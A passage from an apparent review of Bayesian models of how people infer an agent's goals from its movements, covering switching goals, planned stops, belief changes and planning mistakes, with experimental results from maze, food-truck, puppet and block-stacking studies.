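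The usual description of the results also does not suit all the fitted values. Baker and colleagues interpret the γ of 0.25 as consistent with the idea that goals "may switch, but tend to persist across time", which is fair for the online ratings. But the γ fitted to the retrospective ratings implies five changes of mind in 13 moves, and it is hard to believe that participants expected that of someone crossing a room. This γ probably reflects other influences on their answers. For example, the plus sign drew their attention to one part of the path, and someone who mostly looked at the few moves around it would give ratings that a high γ fits well.

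When γ is 0.25, past moves can favor one goal over any other by at most 10 to 1 before the next move, and when γ is 0.65, by at most about 2.6 to 1. These values of γ describe how quickly old evidence lost its influence on the ratings. They can be treated as people's estimates of how often agents change goals only if nothing else reduced that influence.

### Whether people inferred a switch

Participants in both experiments rated the alien's goals but were not asked whether it had changed its mind. When an online rating moves from A to B, the participant may think that the alien has switched to B, or that it was heading to B all along by an inefficient route and A was a bad guess, and the rating is the same in either case.

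The second interpretation is closer to how the researchers made the paths. They chose a single goal for each path, so an alien that went around the wall and then turned toward B had been going to B from the start. The researchers also told participants that each alien was moving toward a goal. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to a path that looks like a change of goal, but not how well they detect a real one.

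Orseau and colleagues cite the 2009 paper for the point that "people often switch from one goal to another" partway along a path. But the participants in its experiments only watched, so the results show what observers allow for when they judge someone else and provide no evidence about how often people switch goals themselves.

A model can reverse its judgment quickly without assuming that the agent changed goals, if it has a better account of mistakes than random noise. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes an agent that collects keys to reach one of several coloured gems. On one path, the agent picks up a key, which makes the yellow gem look likely, and then turns back for another key. The model now favours the blue gem, although it assumes that the agent wanted the same gem throughout and planned badly. In a pilot study with eight people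 and ten paths, the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, but this is weak evidence because so few people took part.

The retrospective experiment is harder to explain in this way, because people gave different answers for different points on a path they had seen in full. Baker and colleagues call it "definitive evidence" that people represent changing goals when judging the past. The result nearly rules out the possibility that people assumed a single goal for the whole path. But participants were asked what the alien "had in mind" at one point after another, so they may have inferred that their answers should vary.

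Another possibility is that participants made little use of hindsight and judged the goal at the mark as if they had not seen the rest of the path. In the 2007 version, the retrospective ratings correlated at 0.89 with different people's online ratings of the same moments. Baker and colleagues had expected a high correlation if people thought that goals changed often, since later moves would then say little about earlier goals. But the correlation would also be high if people ignored the later moves. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how closely two groups agree on the same task, then checking whether the remaining differences between online and retrospective ratings go in the direction the model predicts. In the earlier six-move example, the probability of A at move 5 falls from 0.62 online to 0.37 in hindsight. A similar shift in people's ratings at the turning points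 would be much better evidence of retrospective inference than a high correlation over all trials.

Averaging over participants also hides differences between them. When the mean ratings made A nearly twice as likely as B, each person may have held that moderate opinion, as the model assumes. But the same average could come from a group in which two thirds were nearly certain of A and the rest nearly certain of B, or from a mixture of people who used the whole route and people who looked only at the last step. A correlation of 0.97 with the average is consistent with all three. The correlation also doesn't show whether the model is as confident as people are, because it would stay the same if all the model's probabilities moved halfway toward one third.

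Baker and colleagues can reply that the heuristic does only slightly worse on average because most trials don't test it. On the trials that do, it makes the errors one would expect from a rule that ignores the past. Cross-validation makes it unlikely that the switching-goal model fits better only because it has an extra parameter. The result also doesn't depend on finely chosen parameter values, since they found that the correlations stayed near their best over a wide range.

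These replies are convincing against the fixed-goal model and fairly convincing against the heuristic. On average, people use the earlier part of a path while recent movements are ambiguous, and they let a clear new movement override it. The replies don't settle whether people do this by representing a change of goal, because an observer who discounted old evidence whenever new evidence contradicted it, without considering why, might give much the same ratings.

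The switching-goal model assigns a probability to the agent having changed goals at least once. In the six-move example, with four moves toward A and two toward B, that probability is about 74%. Researchers could show people such a path, ask whether the agent changed its mind, and compare the answers with the model, which Baker and colleagues did not do.

### Asking about changes of mind directly

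As of late 2026, no published study appears to have asked adults to watch a path and say whether the agent's goal had changed. There also seems to be no larger replication of the two maze experiments. Later studies have mostly still asked participants which goals are most likely, but with different kinds of agents. For example, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (2021) used 16 paths, including some where the agent locks itself out of reaching the gem it wants. Evans and colleagues asked adults to rate explanations of a path, but the explanations were about temptation and avoiding it.

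Infant studies are also indirect. Hernik and Southgate, among others, measured whether infants expected an agent to keep its old goal. An infant who looks longer when the agent approaches something new has noticed that an expectation failed, but may not have concluded that the agent now wants something else.

The closest direct evidence comes from children old enough to answer questions. Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, in *Beliefs about desires*, told 4- and 5-year-olds about two puppets who had to choose between unfamiliar fruits, rambutans and African cucumbers. One puppet knew what both fruits tasted like, and the other had never seen them. Both chose the same fruit and took a bite, and the experimenter said that one puppet then changed her mind and wanted a different fruit. When asked which puppet had changed her mind, 15 of 16 children picked the one who had never seen the fruits.

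Another experiment reversed the question. Children heard that one puppet kept eating her rambutan while the other changed her mind and asked for an African cucumber instead. The children were asked which puppet hadn't known what rambutans tasted like, and 13 of 16 chose the one who had changed her mind. If they had all been guessing, 13 or more would have chosen her only about 1% of the time. The 16 don't include four children whom the researchers replaced for failing a comprehension question about the story.

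Suppose, for illustration, that a puppet new to the fruits changes her mind half the time and a knowledgeable one does so 10% of the time. The probability that only the new puppet changes her mind is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that only the knowledgeable one does is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the child knows which puppet is new and that exactly one changed her mind, the odds are therefore 9 to 1 that the new one did. If the child instead knows which puppet changed her mind and has to infer which is new, Bayes' rule also gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is the one who changed, provided that each puppet was equally likely to be new.

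In two further experiments, the puppets reacted to the taste. All 16 children thought that the puppet who said "Yum!" had known the fruits. When the children heard only the reactions, 12 of 16 inferred that the puppet who said "Yuck!" had not known the fruits, as did 12 of 16 other children in a repetition. In *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017) extended this work to seven experiments with children of the same ages. They concluded that children understand that people can be wrong about what they themselves want, and that simpler accounts couldn't explain the children's answers.

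The children thought a change of mind was more likely in someone with something to learn, and they could infer from a change of mind that the person had been ignorant. A single γ in the switching-goal model is therefore too simple even as a description of what young children expect. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the children's answers. Children may think that someone new to the fruits enjoys trying both, in which case choosing the second fruit needn't mean that the first was a disappointment.

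The puppet experiments also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding from an agent's path whether a turn is a new goal, a planned stop or a slip. The children saw no path. The experimenter told them that a puppet had changed its mind, and they only had to say which puppet it was or infer what that puppet had known.

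## Detours that need no change of goal

A person can turn round halfway without having changed her mind or made a mistake. The woman in the street may have planned from the start to post a letter and then go home. Or she may have been walking to a shop, seen from the corner that it was closed, and set off for another. In both cases she acts sensibly and wants the same things throughout, but the switching-goal model would describe either walk as a change of goal.

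### Planned stops

In the subgoal model, the agent may have a list of places to visit before its final goal. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how likely such stops are. In the version in Baker's thesis, the agent adds a stop with probability κ, choosing it at random from all the squares of the grid, and goes on adding stops with the same probability until it fails to add one. Then it chooses a final goal. The probability of exactly n stops is

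P(n stops) = (1 − κ) × κⁿ

When κ = 0, there are no stops, and the model reduces to the fixed-goal model. Baker and colleagues allowed at most one stop in their experiments.

To score a path, the observer cuts it at the moment when the agent first reaches the stop:

P(path | stop, goal) = P(steps up to the stop | stop) × P(steps after the stop | goal)

Each factor comes from the same softmax rule as before. The agent in this model changes direction only on arrival, whereas in the switching-goal model it can do so anywhere.

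An observer who assumes enough stops could explain every wobble in any path. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who usually walks home from work by a fairly direct route. Each small deviation might mean an errand, such as a visit to the market or the post office, but it would be foolish to infer one every time. Bayes' rule guards against this because every added stop lowers an explanation's prior probability. On a grid of 136 squares with κ = 0.6, adding one particular stop multiplies that probability by 0.6/136, or about 1 in 227. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

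Adding a stop to an explanation lowers its prior probability, so the stop must account for enough extra steps to make up for this. Under the softmax rule, a path one step longer than necessary is roughly exp(β) times less probable than a shortest path, or 7.4 times when β = 2. A single one-step detour is therefore better explained as noise. A three-step detour is about 400 times less probable without the stop, so the stop becomes the better explanation.

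Repeated detours through the same place are stronger evidence of a planned stop, because the penalty for assuming a stop applies only once if the agent has the same plan every time. Three trips that each go one step out of the way to pass through the same square favor a stop there by a factor of 7.4 × 7.4 × 7.4, or about 400, which outweighs the penalty of 227. Three detours of the same size through different places would need three different stops, each gaining only a factor of 7.4 against its own penalty of 227. The evidence is stronger still if the agent passes through the same place when setting out from the doctor's office instead of from work. The psychologist Fritz Heider called this pattern equifinality and considered it a mark of intentional action.

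### Predicting the next trip

Baker and colleagues tested the subgoal model in the third experiment of their 2009 paper, with 23 participants from MIT. Participants watched an alien walk to a small orange triangle, the only goal on the screen. They then saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through the place where the alien might have been stopping, and rated on a nine-point scale which route it would take. They did this four times for each alien, seeing a new example path each time while the earlier ones stayed on the screen.

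The experiment had eight conditions, which combined three factors: whether the example paths were direct or indirect, whether there was a wall, and whether the possible stop was near the goal or far from it. A wall made some bends in the path necessary, so every example could pass through the same square simply because the shortest route did.

People predicted the route through the stop after seeing indirect example paths, and the direct route after seeing direct ones. Their expectation of a stop grew with the number of indirect examples and the length of the detours. It was weakest when the alien had taken direct paths across an open room, because those paths shared no square where it could have been stopping.

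| Model | Correlation with people's predictions |
|---|---|
| Subgoal | 0.96 |
| Switching-goal | 0.54 |
| Last-move heuristic | 0.54 |
| Fixed-goal | −0.03 |

These correlations are cross-validated, like those for the first two experiments. The fixed-goal model fails because it predicts the direct route whatever the alien has done before.

The switching-goal model fails because it makes each repeated stop a separate coincidence. Under this model, the alien happens to want the corner first on every trip, then changes its mind when it gets there. If every square were equally likely to attract it, the chance of its choosing the same corner on three further trips would be 1 in 2.5 million. Even an observer who accepted these coincidences would have no reason to expect another on the next trip.

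The researchers helped the switching-goal model by limiting its possible goals to the triangle and the likely stop, and by letting it learn from the examples how often the alien pursued each. Baker's thesis explains that the model could then learn that the alien spent half its time on each goal, but not that the stop came first. A table with a separate switch probability for every pair of goals might have captured the order. The result therefore counts only against models in which switches ignore the previous goal.

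The subgoal model fitted best with β = 5 and κ = 0.6, but it also fitted well with any β of at least 2 and any κ up to 0.95. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about how often people expect planned stops.

### Choosing between kinds of explanation

The switching-goal model fitted people best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants worked out from the clips what kind of goals the aliens had. An ideal observer could do this by comparing the models' marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to all the paths in an experiment, averaged over the possible goals and values of β, γ and κ. A very flexible model gains no unfair advantage from this measure, because it spreads its probability over many paths that never occurred.

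The table gives the logarithms of these probabilities. In each row, the best model has the highest value (closest to zero).

| Experiment | Fixed-goal | Switching-goal | Subgoal | Last-move heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | −773.6 | −641.9 | −651.6 | −778.5 |
| 2 (retrospective) | −1118.5 | −832.4 | −860.1 | −1068.1 |
| 3 (prediction) | −457.2 | −294.3 | −236.5 | −391.5 |

Small differences between logarithms correspond to large ratios. If these are natural logarithms, the switching-goal model's lead of 9.7 over the subgoal model in the first experiment means it gave the paths a probability about 16,000 times higher, and the subgoal model's lead of 57.8 in the third experiment means a factor of about 10²⁵.

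These figures come from the aliens' paths alone, not anyone's ratings, so their agreement with people's judgments was not guaranteed. In all three experiments, the model with the highest marginal likelihood was also the closest to those judgments. But the first two experiments used almost the same paths, so the three experiments provide only two independent cases. The agreement also doesn't hold for lower-ranked models. In the retrospective experiment, the subgoal model explained the paths far better than the last-move heuristic did, yet it matched people's ratings much less closely. Repeatedly asking participants what the alien had in mind may have influenced them as much as the paths did.

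A stronger test would show one group of people aliens that keep returning to the same places and another group aliens that don't, then ask both groups the same question about one ambiguous new path. If people choose a kind of explanation by how well it has worked before, the first group should infer a planned stop and the second a change of mind.

### Several routines for one destination

People often have more than one routine. Someone may stop at the supermarket on the way home on some days and at the gym on others, and an observer doesn't know how many routines the person has. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) extends the subgoal model to infer both the number of routines and the stops in each.

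Their model is nonparametric, which here means that the number of routines has no upper limit. It uses a rule known as the Chinese restaurant process, after the image of customers who tend to sit at tables that are already popular. If the observer has sorted N − 1 paths into routines, the probabilities for the next path are

P(routine k again) = nₖ / (N − 1 + α)

P(a new routine) = α / (N − 1 + α)

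where nₖ is the number of earlier paths that followed routine k, and α sets how readily the observer expects something new. Nakahashi and colleagues used α = 0.015. After seven paths with the same routine, the probability that the eighth will start a new one is only about 0.2%. The observer then combines this prior with the softmax probability of the path under each routine, so that a path which fits the old routine badly enough can still establish a new one.

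In a test of the model, 29 adults in the United States saw the movements of workers in a warehouse with nine items and three delivery points. Each job had one or more lists of items to deliver. Workers could also pick up extra items, but only if these lay on a shortest route, so a worker's path might include an item by coincidence. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and said how many lists there were and what was on them.

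The model's probabilities correlated at 0.973 with the proportion of people who chose each list. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately, 0.495 for a rule that listed everything the worker had collected, and 0.267 for a method that counted how often each combination of items appeared in the paths.

In one job, every worker went out of the way to collect item 5, and each also picked up other things. People and the model inferred a single list containing only item 5, while the alternative models inferred additional lists. In another job, no path contained a detour. People still worked out that there were two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3, because workers collected those items too often for coincidence. Planned stops can therefore leave evidence even when they add no steps, if the observer sees several trips.

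The correlation is very high partly because people were uncertain about only a few lists. They knew from their training that lists existed, so they had to identify the stops but didn't have to decide whether a detour was a planned stop or a change of mind. Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the warehouse is far simpler than real behaviour, and that their workers choose a list without considering how convenient it is.

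They also simulated a helper that watched a worker set off and then fetched one of the items it expected the worker to need. A helper that had learned the routines with their model did almost as well as one given the true lists, even after watching only a few deliveries. Its performance also varied less than that of helpers using the other methods.

When many plans lead to the same goal, people don't seem to consider them all. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, asked 47 adults in Japan to infer what an agent was building from the parts it had collected so far. Each part had several copies, so the agent could build the same object by many routes. People's answers correlated at 0.765 with full inverse planning and at 0.916 with a model that favoured easily predicted plans. Full inverse planning did worse the more parts the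 agent still had to collect. Nakahashi and Yamada had chosen the nine tasks so that the two models would disagree, and a few participants matched full inverse planning better. Still, the result suggests a limit on the razor described above, because an observer counts a route as a detour only after noticing the shorter one.

### Turning back because of what one sees

The other sensible reason for an agent to turn round is that it has learned something. Agents in the maze models cannot learn, because they already know everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models agents who know only what they have seen.

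In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. The campus has two parking spots and three trucks that might use them: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

People judge that the student likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, although the Mexican truck never appears. Passing the Korean truck suggests that he hoped for something better, and turning back when he sees the Lebanese truck shows that he wasn't hoping for that one. So he probably wanted the Mexican truck and thought it might be there. He turns back because his beliefs changed, while his order of preference stayed the same. An observer with the switching-goal model could say only that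 he wanted Lebanese food and then changed his mind.

The model uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the Markov decision problem in which the agent has to act on incomplete information. Its belief consists of a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks. For a single action, the observer's inference has the form

P(beliefs, desires, percept, world | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | world) × P(old belief, desires, world)

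The percept is everything in the agent's line of sight. The factors, read from right to left, describe what the observer thinks before the action, what the agent would see, what it would conclude from that, and what it would then do. The agent's beliefs change with every new view, but its desires stay the same for the whole episode.

An observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, because a strong preference with a low expectation of satisfying it can lead to the same action as a weaker preference with a higher expectation. Suppose that the walk round the building takes the student 2 units of effort and that he would enjoy Mexican food 10 units more than Korean. The walk is then worthwhile if he thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the Mexican truck is there. If he would enjoy Mexican food only 4 units more, he needs to be at least 50% sure.

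In 73 such scenarios, sixteen people rated the agent's liking for each truck and its initial belief about the hidden spot. The table gives the cross-validated correlations of four models with people's average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent already knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

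A model whose agent already knows everything cannot predict what people think the agent believed, and it predicts their judgments of the agent's desires less well than the full model does. Movement cues are a stronger alternative. With ten weights fitted to the ratings, they predicted belief judgments as well as the full model did, although their predictions fell into two clusters and missed most of the variation within each. The full model's 0.91 for desires also reflects only how well it distinguished between seven general types of scenario, such as turning back or going straight to the near truck. Its predictions for individual scenarios within a type added nothing.

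The study shows that people can attribute a turn to a discovery, but not that they prefer this explanation to a change of mind. Participants gave each truck a single rating for the whole walk and could not indicate that the student's tastes had changed.

A second experiment reversed the problem and asked people to infer what the agent had seen. Three food carts stood in unknown places to the north, west and east. The agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, and either A or B might be closed. In one case it looked north, went on until it could see west, and then came back to eat at the north cart. Most of the 176 participants concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. If the agent had found A open in the north, it would have stayed there. If it had seen C in the west, it would have gone on to look for A in the east. It turned back because it had found A closed in the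 west. Over 19 paths, the full model correlated with people's answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model in which the agent knows everything and 0.61 for the movement cues.

### Noticing that someone's knowledge has changed

To recognise a discovery, an observer needs some idea of how knowledge usually changes. People learn things in a moment but rarely forget them as fast. In *Children's Expectations About Epistemic Change*, Briscoe, Zhang and Jara-Ettinger tested whether 52 children aged 5 and 6 expect this. A cartoon creature called a Teebu came out of a house, and the experimenter asked it to stand by whichever of two toys was a "Sarn". It chose a toy, heard whether it was right, and went back inside. Then an identical-looking Teebu came out and chose the other toy. The children had to say whether they had seen one Teebu twice or two different ones.

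When the first answer was right and the second wrong, 20 of 26 children said that there were two Teebus. When the first was wrong and the second right, 13 of 26 said two, 8 said one and 5 were unsure. The difference was significant (p = 0.03). A Teebu told that its first answer was wrong can work out the right one, so a single Teebu could easily have produced the second sequence. Half the children still thought that there were two, perhaps because they didn't expect the Teebu to make that deduction. Zhang, Briscoe and Jara-Ettinger concluded in a related poster, *Children's Expectations about Epistemic Change*, that children also find it unlikely for someone to acquire extensive knowledge quickly.

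Children can also infer what a piece of evidence means from how it changes someone else's belief. Orticio, Gao and Kidd, in *Children learn the meaning of ambiguous evidence from third-party belief revision*, tested 60 children aged 5 to 9 with a detective game. A detective said how strongly she suspected one of two people, found a clue such as a hat, and then gave her new opinion. The children then said whose hat it was. They were right 77% of the time when the detective went from no opinion to a suspicion, and 74% when she became more certain. When the clue weakened her suspicion, so that the hat probably belonged to the other person, they were right only 57% or 55% of the time, close to chance.

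In the easier trials the right answer was also the person the detective had just named, so a child could succeed by repeating that name. Orticio and colleagues reply that children who did this would have been wrong nearly every time in the harder trials, and the children in the study were not. Children aged about seven and a half and older were right 69% of the time when a clue made the detective give up her suspicion, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

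### Separating a switch, a stop and a discovery

The place where someone turns back can help distinguish the explanations. Suppose the woman in the street is walking towards a corner ten squares away, where a side street first comes into view. She turns back, and the observer initially considers a change of goal, a planned stop and a discovery equally likely. For illustration, assume that her goal changes with probability 0.1 after each move, that a planned stop is equally likely at any of the ten squares, and that she turns back half the time because of what she sees from the corner.

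If she turns at the corner, there is a 78% probability that she has discovered something, a 16% probability that she is making a stop, and a 6% probability that she has changed her goal. If she turns after five squares, where nothing new has come into view, she cannot have discovered anything, and the probabilities are 60% for a stop and 40% for a change of goal. If she turns at the same square on another day, the probability of a planned stop rises to 96%.

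The observer can learn more by watching what happens next or by changing the situation.

| Observation | Change of goal | Planned stop | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the turn | Could be anywhere | Where there is something to do | Where something comes into view |
| Next trip, from a different start | No reason to pass the same place | Passes the same place | Goes there only if still unsure what she will find |
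| She learns beforehand what is round the corner | Just as likely to turn | Still makes the stop | Skips the detour |
| What she first wanted becomes available after the turn | Carries on | Carries on | Goes back for it |

An example from the food-truck study illustrates the third of these tests. Baker and colleagues point out that if the wall had a window, their model would sometimes predict that the agent goes to look through it instead of walking round the building. But a student with a letter to post on the far side would still have to walk round.

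A stop and a discovery can also overlap, because the purpose of a stop can be to find something out. One could say the student's immediate goal was to see which truck was in the far spot. This differs from an ordinary errand, such as posting a letter, because his next destination depends on what he finds, while someone who has posted a letter goes on to the same destination whatever else is on the street.

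## Telling a new goal from noise and mistakes

If someone steps the wrong way and nothing has come into view to explain it, an observer can't tell from that step alone whether it was a mistake or the start of a trip somewhere else, because a careless agent and one that often changes goals can be equally likely to take it.

In the corridor with a goal at each end, mistakes and goal changes can make a reversal equally likely. Suppose the observer is sure that the agent has been heading east. An agent with β = 0.5 that never changes its goal will now step west with a probability of 19%. An agent with β = 2 almost never steps away from its current goal, but if it has a 20% chance of changing its goal before each step, it will also step west with a probability of 19%. A step west therefore gives the observer no evidence about which of these two agents it is watching.

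The steps that follow are much more informative. Two steps west in a row are 3.5 times more probable for the fickle agent than for the careless one, and three in a row are 13 times more probable. A step west followed by a step back east is 2.3 times more probable for the careless agent. A careless agent slips independently at each step, so it rarely slips in the same direction several times in a row, whereas a fickle agent usually keeps a new goal for a while.

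The same thing happens in the earlier example, where the agent moves towards A four times and then towards B. There γ is 0.1 and the agent moves away from its current goal with probability 0.2. The table shows how later moves change the probability that the agent still wanted A at move 5.

| What follows move 5 | Probability that the goal at move 5 was A |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.62 |
| One move towards A | 0.83 |
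| Two moves towards A | 0.89 |
| One move towards B | 0.37 |
| Two moves towards B | 0.25 |
| A very long run towards B | 0.20 |

The probability never drops below 0.20, however long the agent keeps moving towards B, because the agent may have slipped at move 5 and changed its goal only at move 6. An observer can become almost certain that the goal has changed and still be unsure exactly when.

The direction of an odd move matters as well as how long it lasts. In the corridor, standing still wastes the same amount whichever end the agent wants to reach, so a change of goal does not explain it. A pause has a probability of 31% if β = 0.5 and 12% if β = 2, whatever the value of γ, so it favours carelessness by 2.6 to 1. In these models, the woman's pause in the street is weak evidence of noise, and her run is strong evidence of a new goal.

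A wrong turn that adds many steps is also better evidence of a new goal than one that adds few. Under the softmax rule, an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more steps it adds, while γ is the same everywhere. For example, a wrong turn that adds six steps is only 5% as probable as the right turn when β = 0.5, and far less probable when β = 2.

### Estimating β and γ separately

Anyone who fits both parameters to data faces the same ambiguity. In 2007, Baker and colleagues noted that their participants' judgments reflected a trade-off between unlikely deviations and changes of goal. In their retrospective experiment, the best β was lower, meaning a noisier agent, when goal changes were less likely in the model. It was between 1 and 1.5 when the model redrew the goal at random before every move, 0.5 or lower with γ = 0.5, and 0.25, the lowest value they tried, with γ = 0.25 or 0.1.

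Very different combinations of β and γ can also fit equally well. In that experiment, β = 0.25 with γ = 0.25 and β = 1 with γ = 0.5 both gave a correlation of 0.94. In the online experiment, all four nonzero values of γ gave a correlation of 0.96 when β was 4.

Longer paths would help to separate the parameters. Suppose an agent can always move towards either A or B, and write ε for the probability that it moves away from its current goal. With the 2007 version of γ, the probability that two moves k steps apart point the same way is

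P(same direction) = ½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)² × (1 − 2γ)ᵏ

Slips reduce the agreement between two moves by the same factor however many steps separate them, while changes of goal reduce it more as the number of steps grows. Suppose one agent has a slip rate of ε = 0.2 and a switch rate of γ = 0.1, and another has ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. If the observer was sure one step earlier that they wanted A, both have a 26% chance of moving towards B. But consecutive moves agree 64% of the time for the agent that slips more and 69% for the one that switches more, while moves five steps apart agree 56% and 52% of the time. Telling these percentages apart takes hundreds of moves, and the maze paths were mostly about 13 moves long.

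A researcher could also estimate β from people who have been told where to go. Every wrong step they take is some kind of error, so the estimate doesn't require assuming a value of γ. The researcher could then keep that β and estimate γ from people who are free to change their minds. To measure what observers expect, the researcher could first ask them to predict the moves of an agent with only one possible destination.

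This assumes that β stays the same across tasks, which the 2009 results give reason to doubt. The best-fitting model's β ranged from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues attribute the high value to the third experiment's less noisy paths. If observers change how careful they assume an agent is depending on which agent they are watching, a β estimated from one group of agents may not apply to another.

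### Mistakes that last for several steps

A long deviation is good evidence against slips, but some mistakes also take many steps to play out. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, give the example of someone who leaves the house without their keys. If they turn back after one step, an observer might think they had taken a step too many. If they walk all the way to the bus stop before turning back, it looks more like a failure to plan. Their goal stayed the same throughout, and a single mistake led to the whole walk.

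The softmax rule handles this badly because its agent knows exactly how good every route is and goes wrong only in choosing individual actions. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model mistakes as a result of limited planning. Their agent looks for a route by exploring a limited number of possible future situations. It follows the best partial route it has found until that route runs out or something unexpected happens, then plans again from where it is.

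The agent decides what to explore next with a noisy version of A*, a standard search method in computer science:

P(explore situation s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s)]/τ)

The term c(s) is the cost of getting to s, and h(s) is a quick estimate of the cost from there to the goal. The parameter τ, written γ in the paper, sets how random the search is and is unrelated to changing goals. The limit on the search varies at random each time the agent plans, and averages 38 situations in the paper's main tests.

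In their puzzle of doors, keys and gems, each key opens one door and is then used up. The agent quickly estimates how far it has left to go from its distance to the gem, ignoring locked doors. If it stops searching too early, it may walk towards a gem, find that it needs another key, and go back for it. It may also use its only key on the first of two doors and permanently lock itself out. An observer with this model therefore expects some backtracking and some failure even when the agent's goal never changes.

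### Testing the replanning model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's actions to infer which rewards it is pursuing. They treated each goal as a reward, which makes the method essentially the fixed-goal model with softmax noise.

In the small pilot study, the replanning model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, and those of inverse reinforcement learning at only 0.51. On the path where the agent goes back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. Inverse reinforcement learning kept favouring the yellow gem well after the agent had turned round, because random noise makes it quite likely that an agent will undo what it has just done. The paper's supplement lists five participants rather than eight, which would make these correlations even weaker evidence.

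On a path where the agent locked itself out, the replanning model inferred the right gem when the agent walked past two more keys and turned towards the first door. Inverse reinforcement learning rated a different gem more likely and stopped updating once the agent could no longer reach any gem.

The researchers also measured how often each method picked out the true goal. In one puzzle, a taxi takes a passenger across a grid, and in another, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In the last, an attacker chooses among 20 kinds of attack on a computer network. The table gives the results three quarters of the way along paths that contained planning mistakes.

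| Puzzle | Replanning model | Inverse reinforcement learning | Same, with the paths known in advance | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Block words (5 goals) | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Network attacks (20 goals) | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did no better than guessing in two of the puzzles, but this is little evidence against its theory of mistakes. The method must compute the value of every action in advance, and it couldn't finish the calculation in puzzles with so many possible situations. The researchers therefore added a version that concentrates its calculations on situations from the test paths, which no real observer could know beforehand. That version picked the right goal about as often as the replanning model but was much less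 confident. Halfway through the block puzzles, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.29, compared with 0.89 for the replanning model.

Plan recognition did best in this table. For each goal, it adds the cost of the agent's path so far to the cost of the best way to finish from there, and compares the total with the cost of the best route from the start. The goal's probability falls exponentially with the difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report these results in their supplement and object that the method needs up to 30 times more computation at each step. It also assumes that the agent can still reach every goal, so it gives no useful answer after an irreversible failure. These objections are fair, but the results show that a simple penalty for wasted effort is often enough to identify the goal, without a detailed account of how the agent went wrong.

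The replanning model also had an advantage because it had produced the paths in the table, using the same parameters that the observer assumed. A harder test used paths from five volunteers, who each worked through 30 puzzles with an assigned goal. The model identified the goal three quarters of the way along each path in 79% of the gem puzzles and 73% of the block puzzles, compared with 73% and 87% on its own paths. It therefore copes reasonably well with human planning. None of the agents or volunteers was supposed to change goals, so the tests don't show how the model would handle someone who did.

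### Wrong goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake to the replanning agent. It sometimes does something other than what it had planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It can also have the wrong goal in mind for a time, as when someone who means to spell "fiery" thinks it is "firey". If g₀ is the original goal and gₜ is the goal at step t, the rule is

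- with probability 1 − ε, gₜ stays the same as gₜ₋₁
- with probability ε, gₜ becomes a goal similar to g₀ if the agent had g₀ in mind, and goes back to g₀ if it did not

In the block puzzle, a similar goal is the same word with its letters in a random order. The observer tries to infer the original goal g₀, not the goal the agent currently has in mind.

The researchers tested the model with two groups of adults in the United States, who watched an agent and repeatedly chose its most likely goal or goals. For the gem puzzle, they analysed the answers of 18 people, who each saw 16 paths. For the block puzzle, 27 people each saw 10 of 16 paths. Some paths had no mistakes, and each of the others showed a particular kind of mistake. The gem puzzle had no mistaken goals, because the gems are hard to confuse with one another.

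The full model correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, better than the softmax model or any version with one kind of mistake removed. These figures come from one set of parameters for each puzzle. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Alanqary and colleagues chose the best parameters for each path and got 0.88 and 0.89, so the good fit doesn't depend on tuning the parameters to each path.

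The individual paths show where the differences come from. In one, two doors stand between the agent and the red gem, and the agent uses a key on the first but can't open the second. People judged the red gem to be the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. The full model did the same. The softmax model gave more probability to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach.

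In another example, the agent means to spell "pear" but stacks the blocks as "paer". People recognised the intended word once all four letters were stacked, and stayed confident while the agent corrected the mistake. The softmax model assigned higher probability to words such as "reap", because they take fewer moves to reach from "paer".

For unintended actions in the gem puzzle, models with only that kind of mistake did slightly better than the full model. The softmax model also did surprisingly well on planning mistakes in the block puzzle. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which an observer can easily attribute to carelessness. One would expect this if the length of a deviation is the main evidence about its cause.

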